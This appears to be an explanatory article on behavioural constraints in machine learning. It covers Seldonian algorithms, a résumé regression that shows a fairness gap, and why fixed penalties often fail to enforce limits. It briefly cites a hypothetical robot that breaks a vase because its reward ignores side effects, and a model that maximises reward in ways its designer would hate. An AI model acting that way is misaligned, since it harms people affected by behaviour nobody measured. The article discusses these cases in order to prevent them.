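# Behavioural constraints in machine learning: why safety limits matter outside reinforcement learning

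## What is a behavioural constraint, and how does it differ from an objective?

Machine learning programs work out how to do a task from examples, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote by hand. Most learning algorithms adjust the program to make a single number, the objective, as small or as large as possible. For a program that forecasts house prices, that number might be its average error, and for one that plays a game, its score. A behavioural constraint requires some other stated measure of the program's behaviour to stay within a limit, even if breaking the limit would improve the objective. For example, a spam filter's objective might be to catch as much junk as possible, under the constraint that it sends no more than one genuine email in a thousand to the junk folder.

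Some of the research on behavioural constraints grew out of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, where a bad choice can wreck a robot or harm a patient. Philip Thomas, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and his collaborators did much to develop the broader claim that even a program that only fits a line to points may need such constraints.

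### One form for every branch

The input to a learning algorithm is data, meaning a whole dataset, such as a table of past house sales, a folder of labelled scans, or a log of what a robot did. The output is a solution, usually a set of numbers called parameters that determine how the finished program responds to new cases. For a straight-line fit, the solution is a slope and an intercept, while for a neural network it can be many millions of weights.

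In supervised learning, the data include the right answers. The task is regression if the answer is a number, such as a price, and classification if it is a label, such as "benign" or "malignant". In unsupervised learning, the data have no answers, and the algorithm looks for structure in them, for instance by building a statistical model of the process that produced them. In reinforcement learning, the solution is a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The feedback is a number called a reward, given after each action. The return is the total reward over one complete run, often with later rewards counting for less. The expected return is the average return over the runs a policy would produce.

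These look like different problems, but people who design algorithms usually pose them the same way. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, a paper in the journal *Science* in 2019, write the common form as a search: among a set Θ of permitted solutions, find the solution θ that maximises an objective f(θ). Two years earlier, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, had spelled out what f is in each branch. In classification it is some measure of how often the classifier picks the correct label. In unsupervised learning it is a measure of how closely the fitted model resembles a target model, and in reinforcement learning it is typically expected return. For regression the usual choice is the mean squared error with a minus sign in front, so that bigger is better:

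f(θ) = −E[(θ(X) − Y)²]

Here X is the program's input (the floor area of a house, say), Y is the true answer, θ(X) is the prediction, and E is the average over all the cases the program could be given. Nobody has all those cases, so the algorithm estimates the average using the m examples in its data. Constraints have the same gap between the true quantity and its estimate, and the gap is more harmful there.

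### What the constraint adds

A constraint needs a second function, the constraint function g(θ), which is zero or less when the behaviour is acceptable and positive when it is not. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a neural network that classifies tumours. The user wants the probability of a false negative, a malignant tumour that the network labels benign, to be at most 0.1%, so g(θ) is that probability minus 0.001. The 0.1% is the constraint level, and it is in units that a doctor already understands.

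An objective has no level that counts as good enough. A classifier that is right 97% of the time is better than one that is right 96% of the time, and 98% would be better still. The constraint on false negatives is either met or not, so rates of 0.05% and 0.09% are equally acceptable under it. A network with a false negative rate of 0.2% fails, however accurate it is overall.

People choose whether to treat a quantity as an objective or a constraint. In type 1 diabetes treatment, for example, a policy sets how much insulin a person injects before a meal. Thomas and colleagues treat keeping blood sugar near its best level as one objective and using less insulin as another, because high insulin over many years has some ill effects. It is reasonable to trade a little of one for a little of the other. They treat dangerously low blood sugar, which can cause coma and death, as a constraint. No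 policy can rule it out completely, so they require that the new policy not make it more prevalent than it was under the physician's original policy. Someone else could classify the three differently, but they would be disagreeing more about medicine and values than about mathematics.

In the 2019 paper, a "behavioral constraint" is strictly a condition on the learning algorithm, which must return, with at least a chosen probability, a solution that satisfies g(θ) ≤ 0. The condition includes a probability because the algorithm has only a sample of data. Its core is the limit on the solution's behaviour, which makes sense without any statistics.

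### Parameters, single outputs and averages

"Keep the program within limits" can mean at least three things, some much harder to enforce than others.

A limit can apply to a system's parameters. A car's cruise control, for example, may have three adjustable settings, or gains, which govern how strongly it reacts to the present error in speed, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. Some combinations of gains hold the speed steady, while others make the car repeatedly speed up and slow down. *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas's doctoral dissertation (2015), describes the general approach for such controllers, in which engineers work out the region of stable gains and the learning algorithm searches only inside it. Anyone can then check whether a controller is within the limit by looking at its three gains. But finding the stable region takes at least an approximate model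 of the system, and nobody has a comparable map from a neural network's weights to its behaviour.

A limit can instead apply to every output. A navigation program for lorries must never propose a route under a bridge that is lower than the lorry, and a single such route breaches the limit no matter how many good routes the program proposes. If the bridge heights are on file, separate software can check each route before the driver sees it, regardless of how the learned part produced it. Control engineers have methods for keeping a whole system out of unsafe states, though Thomas notes that these typically assume a lot of knowledge about how the system moves between states.

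The spam filter's limit is of the remaining kind, a limit on an average over a population. One genuine letter in the junk folder does not violate it, because it applies to the rate of such mistakes over all the letters the filter will ever sort. Compliance cannot be judged from a single decision or from the filter's weights, and has to be measured on data. The same is true of limits on a tumour classifier's false negative rate and on most measures of fairness between groups, such as the difference between a program's average error for men and for women.

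A user can easily say how a solution should behave, but the standard form of a machine learning problem lets the user express this only through the set Θ of permitted solutions or the objective f. Using f means adding a penalty, which causes other problems. Using Θ would mean specifying which solutions behave well. Thomas and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a robot controlled by a neural network, whose owner wants to impose Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, that a robot may not harm a human. The owner knows what harm looks like but not which settings of the network's weights lead to it, and so cannot exclude those settings from Θ.

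A user can turn a limit on single outputs into a limit on an average, which may be the best option when "never" is out of reach. If each run of the robot scores 1 when it hurts someone and 0 when it doesn't, the average score is the frequency of injury, and the user can cap it. The cap makes injuries rare but still allows some. An average limit can also miss a problem that is concentrated in a few cases. A spam filter can junk only one in a thousand legitimate emails overall and still junk every email from one particular correspondent. Someone who cares about that correspondent has to write a separate constraint.

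### From guarantees on return to guarantees on behaviour

The general idea grew out of a narrower worry that an algorithm might propose a policy worse than the one a company or hospital already uses. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses records of decisions made under old policies to compute a lower bound, at a stated confidence level, on the expected return of a new, untried policy. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) builds a learning algorithm on this method. The user chooses a floor for expected return and an acceptable probability of error, and the algorithm ensures that the chance of its returning a policy below the floor is no greater than that probability. If it cannot find a policy that meets the floor with the required confidence, it returns "No Solution Found". Thomas and his colleagues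 tested the algorithm on two standard toy problems and on a digital marketing task with data from a Fortune 20 company.

Conservative policy iteration, a method from 2002, also guaranteed improvement with high confidence. But Thomas and colleagues found that on their small grid puzzle, it needed more data to make one change to the policy than their entire experiment covered. The main advance in 2015 was reducing the data needed for such a guarantee to a practical amount.

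In this work, "safe" meant that return would not fall. The dissertation of September 2015 defines a method as safe if, with high confidence, every change it makes to the policy is an improvement. Thomas acknowledges that this definition leaves out a problem, which is that an algorithm may maximise the return correctly but in a way its designer would hate. He quotes Norbert Wiener's 1964 warning that a goal-seeking machine grants what its owner asks for and not what the owner should have asked for. He knew of no specific remedy in the literature except adjusting the rewards by trial and error, and the dissertation does not supply one. Its closing list of open questions covers tighter statistical bounds, better ways to choose candidate policies, cheaper searches and methods for environments that drift over time. The list does not include either of the later extensions, to behaviours other than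 return or to regression and classification, and the review of related work excludes safety in other branches of AI as out of scope.

Both extensions followed quickly. *Science* received the first version of the later paper in November 2016, fourteen months after the dissertation, and published the paper in November 2019. The 2017 preprint already has the general framework, in which the user supplies g, and algorithms for regression and reinforcement learning. The 2019 paper adds a classification algorithm that lets the user type in an expression for g built from common statistics, such as the false positive rate among women. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that satisfy such constraints with the required probability Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Asimov's *Foundation*. They credit the 2015 algorithms with starting this line of research.

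The old guarantee fits inside the new framework, and a few lines of algebra show how. In the reinforcement learning version, write H for the record of one run, θ₀ for the policy now in use and r′(H) for a score, chosen by the user, that is lower when the run contains more of the unwanted behaviour. The constraint function is

g(θ) = E[r′(H) | θ₀] − E[r′(H) | θ]

which is the old policy's average score minus the new one's. It is zero or less exactly when the new policy does at least as well on that score. Now let r′ be the ordinary return. The two averages become the expected returns f(θ₀) and f(θ), and g(θ) ≤ 0 says only that f(θ) ≥ f(θ₀). That is the 2015 guarantee, with the old policy's return as the floor. In other words it is a behavioural constraint for a user who regards one thing as undesirable, a fall in the objective.

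A guarantee on return can allow a policy that causes more low blood sugar. Suppose the return in the diabetes problem loses one point for each hour a day that blood sugar is too high or too low. A new policy removes three hours of high sugar and adds one hour of low sugar. The return rises by two points, so the guarantee allows the policy. If r′ is instead minus the number of hours of low sugar, then g(θ) = 1 and the constraint rules the policy out.

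The mathematical difference between a behavioural constraint and an objective is smaller than it may seem. The dissertation's analysis works for any return between 0 and 1, whatever it measures. A user in 2015 could have used low blood sugar as the return and had a guarantee about it. But the algorithm allowed only one return, so it would then have optimised for low blood sugar and nothing else. Separating what to maximise from what to limit is the conceptual step, and it need not be confined to reinforcement learning. Supervised learning is easier in one respect, because an analyst can run any candidate classifier over the same labelled examples and count its mistakes, whereas the performance of an untried policy has to be estimated from records of what other policies did.

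### What the framework does not claim

Thomas and colleagues' framework is for users who know what behaviour they do not want but have had no effective way to specify this to the algorithm. They state at the outset that it does not give machines a sense of morality or human-like values, or prevent undesirable behaviour that the user never considered.

The second disclaimer matters more in practice. Wiener worried about foresight, and a user who sets constraints still needs it. The user has to foresee harms, while the designer of a reward has to foresee every way of earning it. Foreseeing harms is often easier, since a person can recognise a dangerous drop in blood sugar without knowing which policies cause it. But constraints don't address harms that nobody thought to name. The user must also choose how to measure harm. Thomas and colleagues say that the statistic they use for discrimination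 in their examples does not capture every type of discrimination, so an algorithm that keeps it within its limit may still be unfair by some other standard.

They present the experiments only as proof that such algorithms can be built. They say the resulting insulin policies and classifiers are not ready to deploy.

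## Why can a learner misbehave when nothing rewards it for misbehaving?

A learning algorithm can produce harmful behaviour without prejudiced data or a reward that it could collect by cheating, which are the kinds of causes people tend to look for. Thomas and colleagues give a small artificial example in the supplement to their *Science* paper. It uses least-squares regression, the ordinary way of fitting a straight line to points, and a page of algebra is enough to check what the algorithm does.

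### The résumé example

An employer wants software that predicts job applicants' aptitude from their résumés, so that staff need to read only the most promising ones. The applicants come from two groups of equal size, A and B, which could be women and men. Aptitude, Y, averages +1 in group A and −1 in group B, and within each group it follows a bell curve with variance 1. Each résumé has a quality score, X, equal to the applicant's aptitude plus random noise with mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups, so the scores don't systematically overstate or understate aptitude in either group. The software receives the score but not the group, and is trained on 1,000 past applicants whose true aptitude the employer has since observed.

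Thomas and colleagues do not call it discrimination if the software predicts higher aptitude for A than for B, because A's aptitude really is higher on average. They call it discrimination if the predictions are too high on average for one group and too low for the other. Their measure is the gap in mean error:

d = (average of prediction − Y in group A) − (average of prediction − Y in group B)

To find the least-squares line, let the prediction be θX, a line through the origin with slope θ. Its mean squared error is

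E[(θX − Y)²] = θ²E[X²] − 2θE[XY] + E[Y²] = 3θ² − 4θ + 2

The average of Y² is 2 in both groups, which is the variance of 1 plus the squared mean of 1. The noise adds 1, so the average of X² is 3. The noise is unrelated to aptitude, so the average of XY is still 2. The error is smallest at θ = 2/3, where it is also 2/3. An intercept would only add its square to the error, so no other line does better.

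Group A's average score is 1, so its average prediction is 2/3, a third of a point too low. Group B's average prediction is −2/3, a third of a point too high. The gap d is therefore −2/3, or about −0.67, which is large given that most aptitudes lie between −3 and 3. Thomas and colleagues also generated 10,000 training sets and fitted a line to each, and the average gap was again −0.67.

The line does this because a résumé score depends partly on luck. A very high score more often comes from a good applicant with a lucky résumé than from an exceptional applicant with an ordinary one, so the most accurate guess is closer to the overall average than the score is. Lee and Chen (2026) give the general rule in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*: among people whose true outcome is y, the average error of a least-squares prediction is (R² − 1)(y − mean), where R²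 is the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for. In the résumé example, R² is 2/3 and the mean is 0, so the average error is −y/3. People with an aptitude of +1 get predictions that are a third of a point too low on average, whichever group they belong to. Group A does worse overall because more of its members have high aptitude.

The complaint is older than machine learning. According to *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018), Anne Cleary defined a test in the 1960s as biased for a subgroup if the regression line fitted to everyone gives predictions that are consistently too high or too low for that subgroup's members. The résumé line is biased by this definition too. Cleary used the definition to compare SAT scores with college grades at three state-supported schools.

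### Ruling out the usual explanations

Some common explanations for this kind of gap do not apply here. The groups are the same size, so the algorithm is not fitting a majority at a minority's expense. The recorded aptitudes are the true ones, so the labels are not biased, and future applicants come from the same population as past ones. More data would make the gap more certain without shrinking it, because with an unlimited supply the algorithm would return exactly (2/3)x and the gap would be exactly −2/3.

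Perhaps a straight line is too crude. The supplement rejects this on the ground that (2/3)x has the lowest mean squared error of all possible predictors, curved ones included. That is not quite right. The derivation in its appendix replaces the two bell curves, centred on +1 and −1, with one wider bell curve centred on zero. The two distributions have the same mean and variance but not the same shape. Done without that step, the calculation runs as follows. Applicants with score x have an average aptitude of (x + 1)/2 if they are in A and (x − 1)/2 if they are in B, and the chance that such an applicant is in A is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Weighting the two averages by these chances gives the best possible prediction:

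E[Y | X = x] = x/2 + tanh(x/2)/2

The function tanh is S-shaped and ranges from −1 to 1. This curve has a mean squared error of about 0.662, compared with 0.667 for the line, and a gap of about −0.65. The supplement's conclusion still holds after the correction, because using a straight line accounts for only about a fortieth of the gap.

The gap appears even though the software is never given an applicant's group, so hiding the group does not protect anyone. Revealing it would help. If the employer fits a separate line to each group, the mean error in each is zero, the gap disappears and the mean squared error falls to 0.5. Thomas and colleagues accept that this can work under three conditions. First, the software needs each new applicant's group, which résumés usually do not state. Second, there has to be enough data. In a variant with a different spread of applicants and only five training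 examples per group, separate lines left an average gap of 0.42. Third, the employer has to regard over-prediction and under-prediction as equally important, point for point, because least squares balances only the raw errors. The method also gives two applicants with identical résumés predictions a full point apart because of their group, which many employers could not accept.

Thomas and colleagues conclude that the root cause is the objective, since the line with the smallest squared error is not the line with the smallest gap. This is right, but the gap also depends on imperfect information. The same objective produces no gap if the software knows the group or if résumé scores contain no noise, but nearly every real prediction is made with imperfect information.

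### What it costs to close the gap

For a line with slope θ, the average error is θ − 1 in group A and 1 − θ in group B, so d = 2(θ − 1). If the employer sets a constraint level of 0.1, the constraint function is g(θ) = |d| − 0.1. The slope then has to be between 0.95 and 1.05, and the most accurate choice in that range is 0.95. The formula for the error shows how much error the constraint adds.

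| Slope θ | Size of the gap | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.833 | 0.333 | 0.750 |
| 0.950 | 0.100 | 0.908 |
| 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |

Meeting the constraint raises the error by 36%. Halving the gap raises the error by only 12.5%, but further reductions raise it more steeply because it grows with the square of the distance from the best slope. Allowing curves makes little difference, since the best curve with a gap of 0.1 has an error of about 0.878.

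The accuracy lost to such a constraint depends heavily on how noisy the data are. Lee and Chen build a related constraint into regression, requiring that the errors neither rise nor fall with the true outcome. In simulations with little noise and five input variables, this raised the mean squared error from about 0.25 to 0.30. With more noise and only two inputs, the error rose from about 0.99 to 3.01. The outcomes there have a variance of 1.5, so guessing the average for everyone would have given about half the error of the constrained predictions, which were useless for individual cases even though they met the constraint.

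### Why this needs no agent and no reward

If the objective doesn't account for a behaviour, nothing steers the algorithm away from it. In their 2017 preprint, Thomas and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. Two solutions may score equally well even though one behaves badly in a respect unrelated to the objective, and the algorithm might return either. Or the bad behaviour may correlate with a higher score in a way nobody anticipated, as in the résumé example, so the algorithm tends to return the badly behaved solution.

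In practice, models often tie on average performance but behave differently. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained sets of models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets a training run's random starting point. The models did about equally well on held-out data of the kind they were trained on. Their results diverged on stress tests, which measure a particular behaviour, such as accuracy on one subgroup or on altered images. The researchers found this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. A training process that responds only to average performance picks arbitrarily among the models that perform well, even if another of them behaves as the user wants.

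Whether a constraint reduces performance depends on which of these problems the user has. When several solutions meet the objective equally well, a constraint can rule some out without lowering performance, and D'Amour and colleagues suggest that enforcing the desired behaviour need not reduce ordinary performance. When the objective and the harm are correlated, the constraint does lower performance. D'Amour and colleagues describe a medical example, a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they judged cancerous, so it was useful evidence in the training images, and a classifier that ignored it might have scored worse on them. But the ink would not be there if the network were helping to make the diagnosis.

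Researchers who worried about this problem in 2016 were thinking mostly of agents, programs that act in an environment. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. The reward is the same whether or not the vase breaks, so the robot will probably knock it over if that is quicker. They write that the designer should have formalised something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

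Least-squares regression has no environment to disrupt, takes no sequence of actions and has no reward to exploit. It solves an equation once. Yet it can still make group A's predictions worse for a slight improvement in its objective, just as an agent can break the vase for a slight gain in reward. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be much more likely in complex environments, which is plausible because an agent has many more ways to gain by causing harm that nobody measures. So reinforcement learning can worsen a problem that also exists without it.

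The argument shows that an unmeasured behaviour can go wrong, but not how often it does. Accuracy and good behaviour frequently go together. For example, a tumour classifier that makes fewer mistakes overall will often miss fewer malignant tumours too, and then the user doesn't need a constraint. But the user can't tell from the objective's value alone whether a constraint is needed.

### Would a better objective be enough?

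A natural reply is that the employer chose the wrong objective. If the gap matters, the designer should have written an objective that reflects it. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that side effects can be seen this way, as something for each designer to handle task by task, but they think the problems are similar enough across tasks to be worth solving in general.

Sometimes the reply is correct. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one example of the software that health systems use to select patients for extra help. Software of this type affects millions of people. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The software predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for illness, but unequal access to care made cost a poor stand-in. The score predicted cost about equally well for both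 groups. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The sensible remedy here is to predict illness instead of cost. A constraint would also have needed some measure of illness.

The résumé example has no such mistake to correct, because its target is true aptitude, which is what the employer wants to know. Minimising average absolute error instead of squared error does not help much. It moves the best slope from 0.667 to about 0.674 and leaves a gap of about 0.65. Any objective that only rewards closeness to each applicant's true aptitude does not measure the gap between groups.

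The reply also assumes that the designer knows what went wrong. Thomas and colleagues point out that the cause in their example is easy to miss or get wrong, even though the method is one of the best understood in statistics and they wrote the process that generated the data. An employer with only 1,000 records might reasonably blame the small sample, collect more data and end up with the same line. The employer can limit the gap to 0.1 without knowing what causes it, as with low blood sugar in the diabetes example.

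If the employer adds the gap to the objective as a penalty on top of the squared error, someone has to decide how much squared error a point of gap is worth. The employer's limit of 0.1 does not determine that number.

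## Can a penalty in the objective do the work of a constraint?

The employer in the résumé example wants accurate predictions and a gap of at most 0.1 between the two groups' mean errors. A common way to pursue both is a fixed penalty. The employer picks a constant λ in advance, multiplies the size of the gap by it and adds the result to the squared error. The algorithm then makes the total as small as it can:

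total = mean squared error + λ|d|

The constant λ is the penalty's coefficient. The gap has no influence on the line when λ is zero and outweighs everything else when λ is large enough. The employer can reach the limit of 0.1 only by finding a coefficient that happens to produce it.

### When the right coefficient is enough

For the résumé line, such a coefficient exists. With a slope θ between 2/3 and 1, the mean squared error is 3θ² − 4θ + 2 and the gap has size 2(1 − θ), so the total is

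3θ² − 4θ + 2 + 2λ(1 − θ)

The penalised objective is smallest where its derivative, 6θ − 4 − 2λ, is zero, which gives a slope of θ = (2 + λ)/3. This formula holds until the coefficient λ reaches 1, where the gap closes, and larger coefficients leave the slope at 1. A coefficient of 0.85 gives a slope of 0.95 and a gap of exactly 0.1, so it produces the same line as the constraint. A coefficient of 0.4 leaves a gap of 0.4, four times the limit.

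If the employer relaxes the limit slightly from 0.1, the squared error falls by about 0.85 times the change. This rate, 0.85, is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), a paper on deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), states the general rule for when the objective and the constraint function are both convex. Convex roughly means bowl-shaped, so that a straight line between two points on the graph never dips below the graph. If the coefficient equals the Lagrange multiplier, the constrained solution is then among those that minimise the penalised total. If the objective is also strictly convex, with no straight stretches, as the squared error of the résumé line is, the constrained solution is the only one that does.

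But the employer would have to know the multiplier, which depends on the data in a way the limit does not. Suppose the noise in the résumé scores had a variance of 2 instead of 1. The penalised slope would then be (2 + λ)/4, and the old coefficient of 0.85 would leave a gap of about 0.58. The employer would need a coefficient of 1.8 to meet the limit. The coefficient also depends on the units. If the employer multiplies all the scores and aptitudes by ten, the limit becomes 1 and the coefficient has to become 8.5, because the squared error grows a hundredfold and the gap only tenfold.

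An employer can choose a limit on the gap before seeing any data, but the scale of the coefficient λ depends on the squared error of the solution, which the employer usually doesn't know. Thomas and colleagues give this as their reason for asking users for a limit rather than a coefficient.

### When no coefficient works

Neural networks are not convex, and without convexity there may be no right penalty coefficient. Ramirez and colleagues show this with a one-variable problem, which is to minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε. Over this range cos x falls and sin x rises, so the best choice is the largest x that the limit allows. For ε = 0.5, that is π/6, where sin x is 0.5 and cos x is about 0.87.

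With a fixed penalty, the task becomes minimising cos x + λ sin x. This total is 1 at x = 0 and λ at x = π/2, and its graph is an arch between them, so the minimum is always at one end. If λ is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. If λ is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which easily meets the limit but makes cos x as large as possible. At λ = 1 the two ends tie. The Lagrange multiplier in this problem is about 0.58, and using it as λ makes π/6 the highest point of the arch.

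The two examples differ in the shape of the trade-off. If the employer plots the lowest achievable error against the size of the gap, the curve sags and its slope is different at every point, so a coefficient picks out the point with the matching slope. The same plot for the cosine problem is a quarter circle that bulges outwards, and a straight line pushed up from below touches it only at the ends. Ramirez and colleagues point out that checking for such a bulge near the limit requires knowing the trade-off there, which means solving the constrained problem first.

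This example proves that a fixed penalty can fail completely, but it does not show how often this happens in real networks. Ramirez and colleagues give the practical example of networks that have to obey the equations of physics. They say that fixed weights on the equations typically lead to solutions that either violate them or satisfy them but perform much worse.

They exempt from their criticism an older kind of penalty, which applies only to the amount by which a solution exceeds the limit. In the cosine problem, that means minimising

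cos x + λ max(0, sin x − 0.5)

Any coefficient above √3, about 1.73, now puts the minimum at exactly π/6. For the employer, the same change gives a penalty of λ max(0, |d| − 0.1), and any λ of 0.85 or more produces a gap of exactly 0.1. The coefficient now only has to be large enough, because the limit is written into the penalty.

In theory, this kind of penalty can replace a constraint. Training may still fail, because most algorithms improve a solution in small steps and can get stuck. With λ = 2 in the cosine problem, an algorithm that starts from any x above about 1.1 will move towards π/2 and stay there. Ramirez and colleagues got constrained training to find the right answer to this problem at every limit they tried, but only after they damped the swings of the multiplier.

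### Finding the coefficient by trial and error

Even if a good coefficient exists, someone has to find it, and each attempt requires a full training run. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and required that at most 50% of its connections be active. They first tried a very small coefficient, which left 84.5% of the connections active, and a large one, which left 25.3% active. They then repeatedly narrowed the range between the two coefficients, and the seventh run came within a percentage point of the target.

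These seven runs are weaker evidence than they seem. The final network had 50.5% of its connections active, slightly over the 50% limit, and the second run was already well below it. Ramirez and colleagues say that overshooting hurts performance, but the training accuracies they list hardly differ: 99.97% for the network with 25.3% active and 99.99% for the final one. Someone who only needed to be under 50% could have stopped after two runs, though the search is necessary when overshooting does hurt performance.

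Overshooting was costly in their other experiment, which used 400 points in two equal classes. A simple classifier gives each point a probability of being in class 0, and the constraint required the average of these probabilities to be at least 70%. Since only half the points are in class 0, meeting the constraint means giving up some accuracy. Ramirez and colleagues took 20 values from 0 to 100 and tried each one as a fixed coefficient. They then used the same values as step sizes in constrained training, where the step size sets how fast the multiplier changes during the run. A selection of the results shows the pattern:

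| Value tried | Average probability, fixed penalty | Accuracy, fixed penalty | Average probability, multiplier | Accuracy, multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.0% | 99.75% | 59.6% | 96.25% |
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 99.75% | 70.0% | 84.25% |
| 1 | 54.2% | 99.5% | 70.0% | 84.25% |
| 2.15 | 75.0% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 84.25% |
| 4.6 | 88.9% | 50.25% | 70.0% | 84.25% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 50.0% | 70.0% | 84.25% |

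None of the 20 coefficients produced exactly 70%, while 15 of the 20 step sizes did. The closest coefficient that met the constraint reduced accuracy by ten percentage points more than necessary. The other five step sizes were the smallest, including zero, which made the multiplier grow too slowly to reach its final value before training ended.

That final value was about 1.83, between two neighbouring coefficients on the list, 1 and 2.15. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search may well find a coefficient in that interval that works. The experiment is therefore evidence that the range of useful coefficients can be narrow when the range of useful step sizes is wide, not proof that penalties cannot solve this problem. A run took about five seconds, so a finer search would have been quick here, but the extra runs would matter a great deal for a network that takes weeks to train.

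The search gets much harder with several requirements, because the penalty coefficients affect one another. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) trained a video-game character to reach a goal while following up to three rules. The character had to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. Breaking a rule reduced the reward by a set penalty, and the researchers tried seven sizes for each penalty, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward.

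With only the marker rule, all seven penalties produced a character that followed it, and many of these characters were also good at reaching the goal. With the lava rule added, there were 49 combinations of penalties, and two of them produced a character that followed both rules and did well at the main task. With all three rules, none of the 343 combinations produced a character that followed every rule and did well at the main task.

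A finer grid might have contained some penalty combinations that worked. Reinforcement learning also doesn't reliably find the best policy for a given reward, so the training, rather than the penalties, may have caused some of the failures. Roy and colleagues accept that expert knowledge or a smarter search would help to some extent. Still, a developer who ran all 343 combinations would have found none that worked.

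### A limit that nobody wrote down

Ramirez and colleagues' third argument would hold even if coefficients were easy to find. A constraint states a level that the model must meet, so anyone can check whether it does, and a team that relaxes the level visibly changes the requirement. With a fixed penalty, the team can relax the requirement by lowering a coefficient, which looks like ordinary tuning. They imagine developers of a classifier that is supposed to have no fairness gap, who lower the coefficient, gain some accuracy and report only the accuracy. They also imagine a language model that should never give an unsafe response but gives a few in exchange for being slightly more helpful, a trade nobody agreed to.

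These cases are invented, and the argument is more about how organisations behave than about mathematics. A careful team could write down a limit, train with a penalty and reject any model that exceeds the limit. That would answer most of the objection about accountability, though the team might have to train many models before one passed. A team can also set a constraint too loosely, and nobody may object, but the constraint does give outsiders a specific number to challenge.

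### Can a single reward express the goal?

The reward hypothesis in reinforcement learning, due to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. If that is true without qualification, a constraint on a policy is only an indirect way of describing some reward.

A small example illustrates a problem with this view. A delivery robot repeatedly chooses between a risky short cut, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and a safe road, with a reward and cost of 0. The owner wants as much reward as possible with an average cost of at most 0.3. If the robot takes the short cut with probability p, its average reward and average cost are both p, so the best policy is to take the short cut 30% of the time.

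No single reward, worth a for the short cut and b for the safe road, can make this 30% policy the only best one. The average reward is b + p(a − b), so the robot should always take the short cut if a is larger than b, and never take it if a is smaller. If they are equal, every value of p is equally good. A fixed penalty changes the value of the short cut to 1 − λ, and the Lagrange multiplier, which is 1, produces the tie. The right policy is then among the best, but so is taking the short cut every time, which is more than three times as often as permitted.

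This failure has a different cause from the one in the cosine problem. The robot's problem is convex but not strictly convex, because its trade-off is a straight line, so the guarantee of a unique answer does not apply.

Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, uses a nearly identical two-action problem with a threshold of one half. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning problem.) He calls the idea that knowing the right multiplier turns a constrained problem into an ordinary one the "scalarization fallacy", and compares it to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice wins equally often, on average, whatever she does. She still has good reason to mix her moves, because Bob could exploit any other habit, but her average winnings against his current strategy don't reflect this.

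He concludes that the reward hypothesis is limiting for problems with constraints of this kind. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) reach a similar result for a broad family of problems that includes constrained ones. They show that a reward that depends only on the current situation and action, and not on time, cannot express these problems in general. But if the delivery robot keeps a record of its trips, the reward can depend on that record, so the owner can reward the first three short cuts in every ten trips and penalise any more. Like the penalty on excess, this writes the limit into the reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues accordingly set out to specify the conditions that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, rather than simply affirm or reject it.

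Szepesvári notes that randomness is hard to justify in many applications, because people will ask who is accountable for a decision and why two customers got different treatment. If the robot may not randomise or keep records, its best policy is always to take the safe road, which any λ above 1 produces. But the owner then loses all of the 0.3 in average reward. The amount of randomness needed is often small. Szepesvári cites a textbook result that in a problem with finitely many situations and actions and n constraints, some optimal policy randomises in at most n situations.

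Roy and colleagues make an objection that may matter more to engineers. Even if the hypothesis is true and a suitable reward exists for every goal, that reward may be too complicated for a person to write down. Penalising the right thing is not always enough either. In Thomas and colleagues' insulin experiment, an algorithm whose reward penalised low blood sugar still often proposed policies that made it more common.

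### Preferences and trade-offs

Ramirez and colleagues still recommend penalties when the quantity is a preference rather than a requirement, or when it is a rough proxy with no clear threshold. For example, a designer may want a network's weights to be small because that tends to help it with new data, but no particular size is unacceptable, so any limit set by a constraint would be arbitrary.

Choosing a limit can also require trial runs. Roy and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers had to train an agent without constraints to learn what range of costs to expect before they could set sensible limits. Roy and colleagues instead count how often a behaviour occurs, so every limit is a percentage of the time. This works for a behaviour such as standing on lava, but less well for a harm whose severity varies.

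Penalties are also simpler to use. A developer adds one term to the loss and keeps the same training software, and moderate tuning often gives an acceptable result. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and the remedies add more settings to tune. Ramirez and colleagues reply that these are reasons to develop better constrained methods. That is a good answer for a team whose model must meet a legal limit, but a team that only wants a somewhat smaller model has little reason to accept the extra difficulty.

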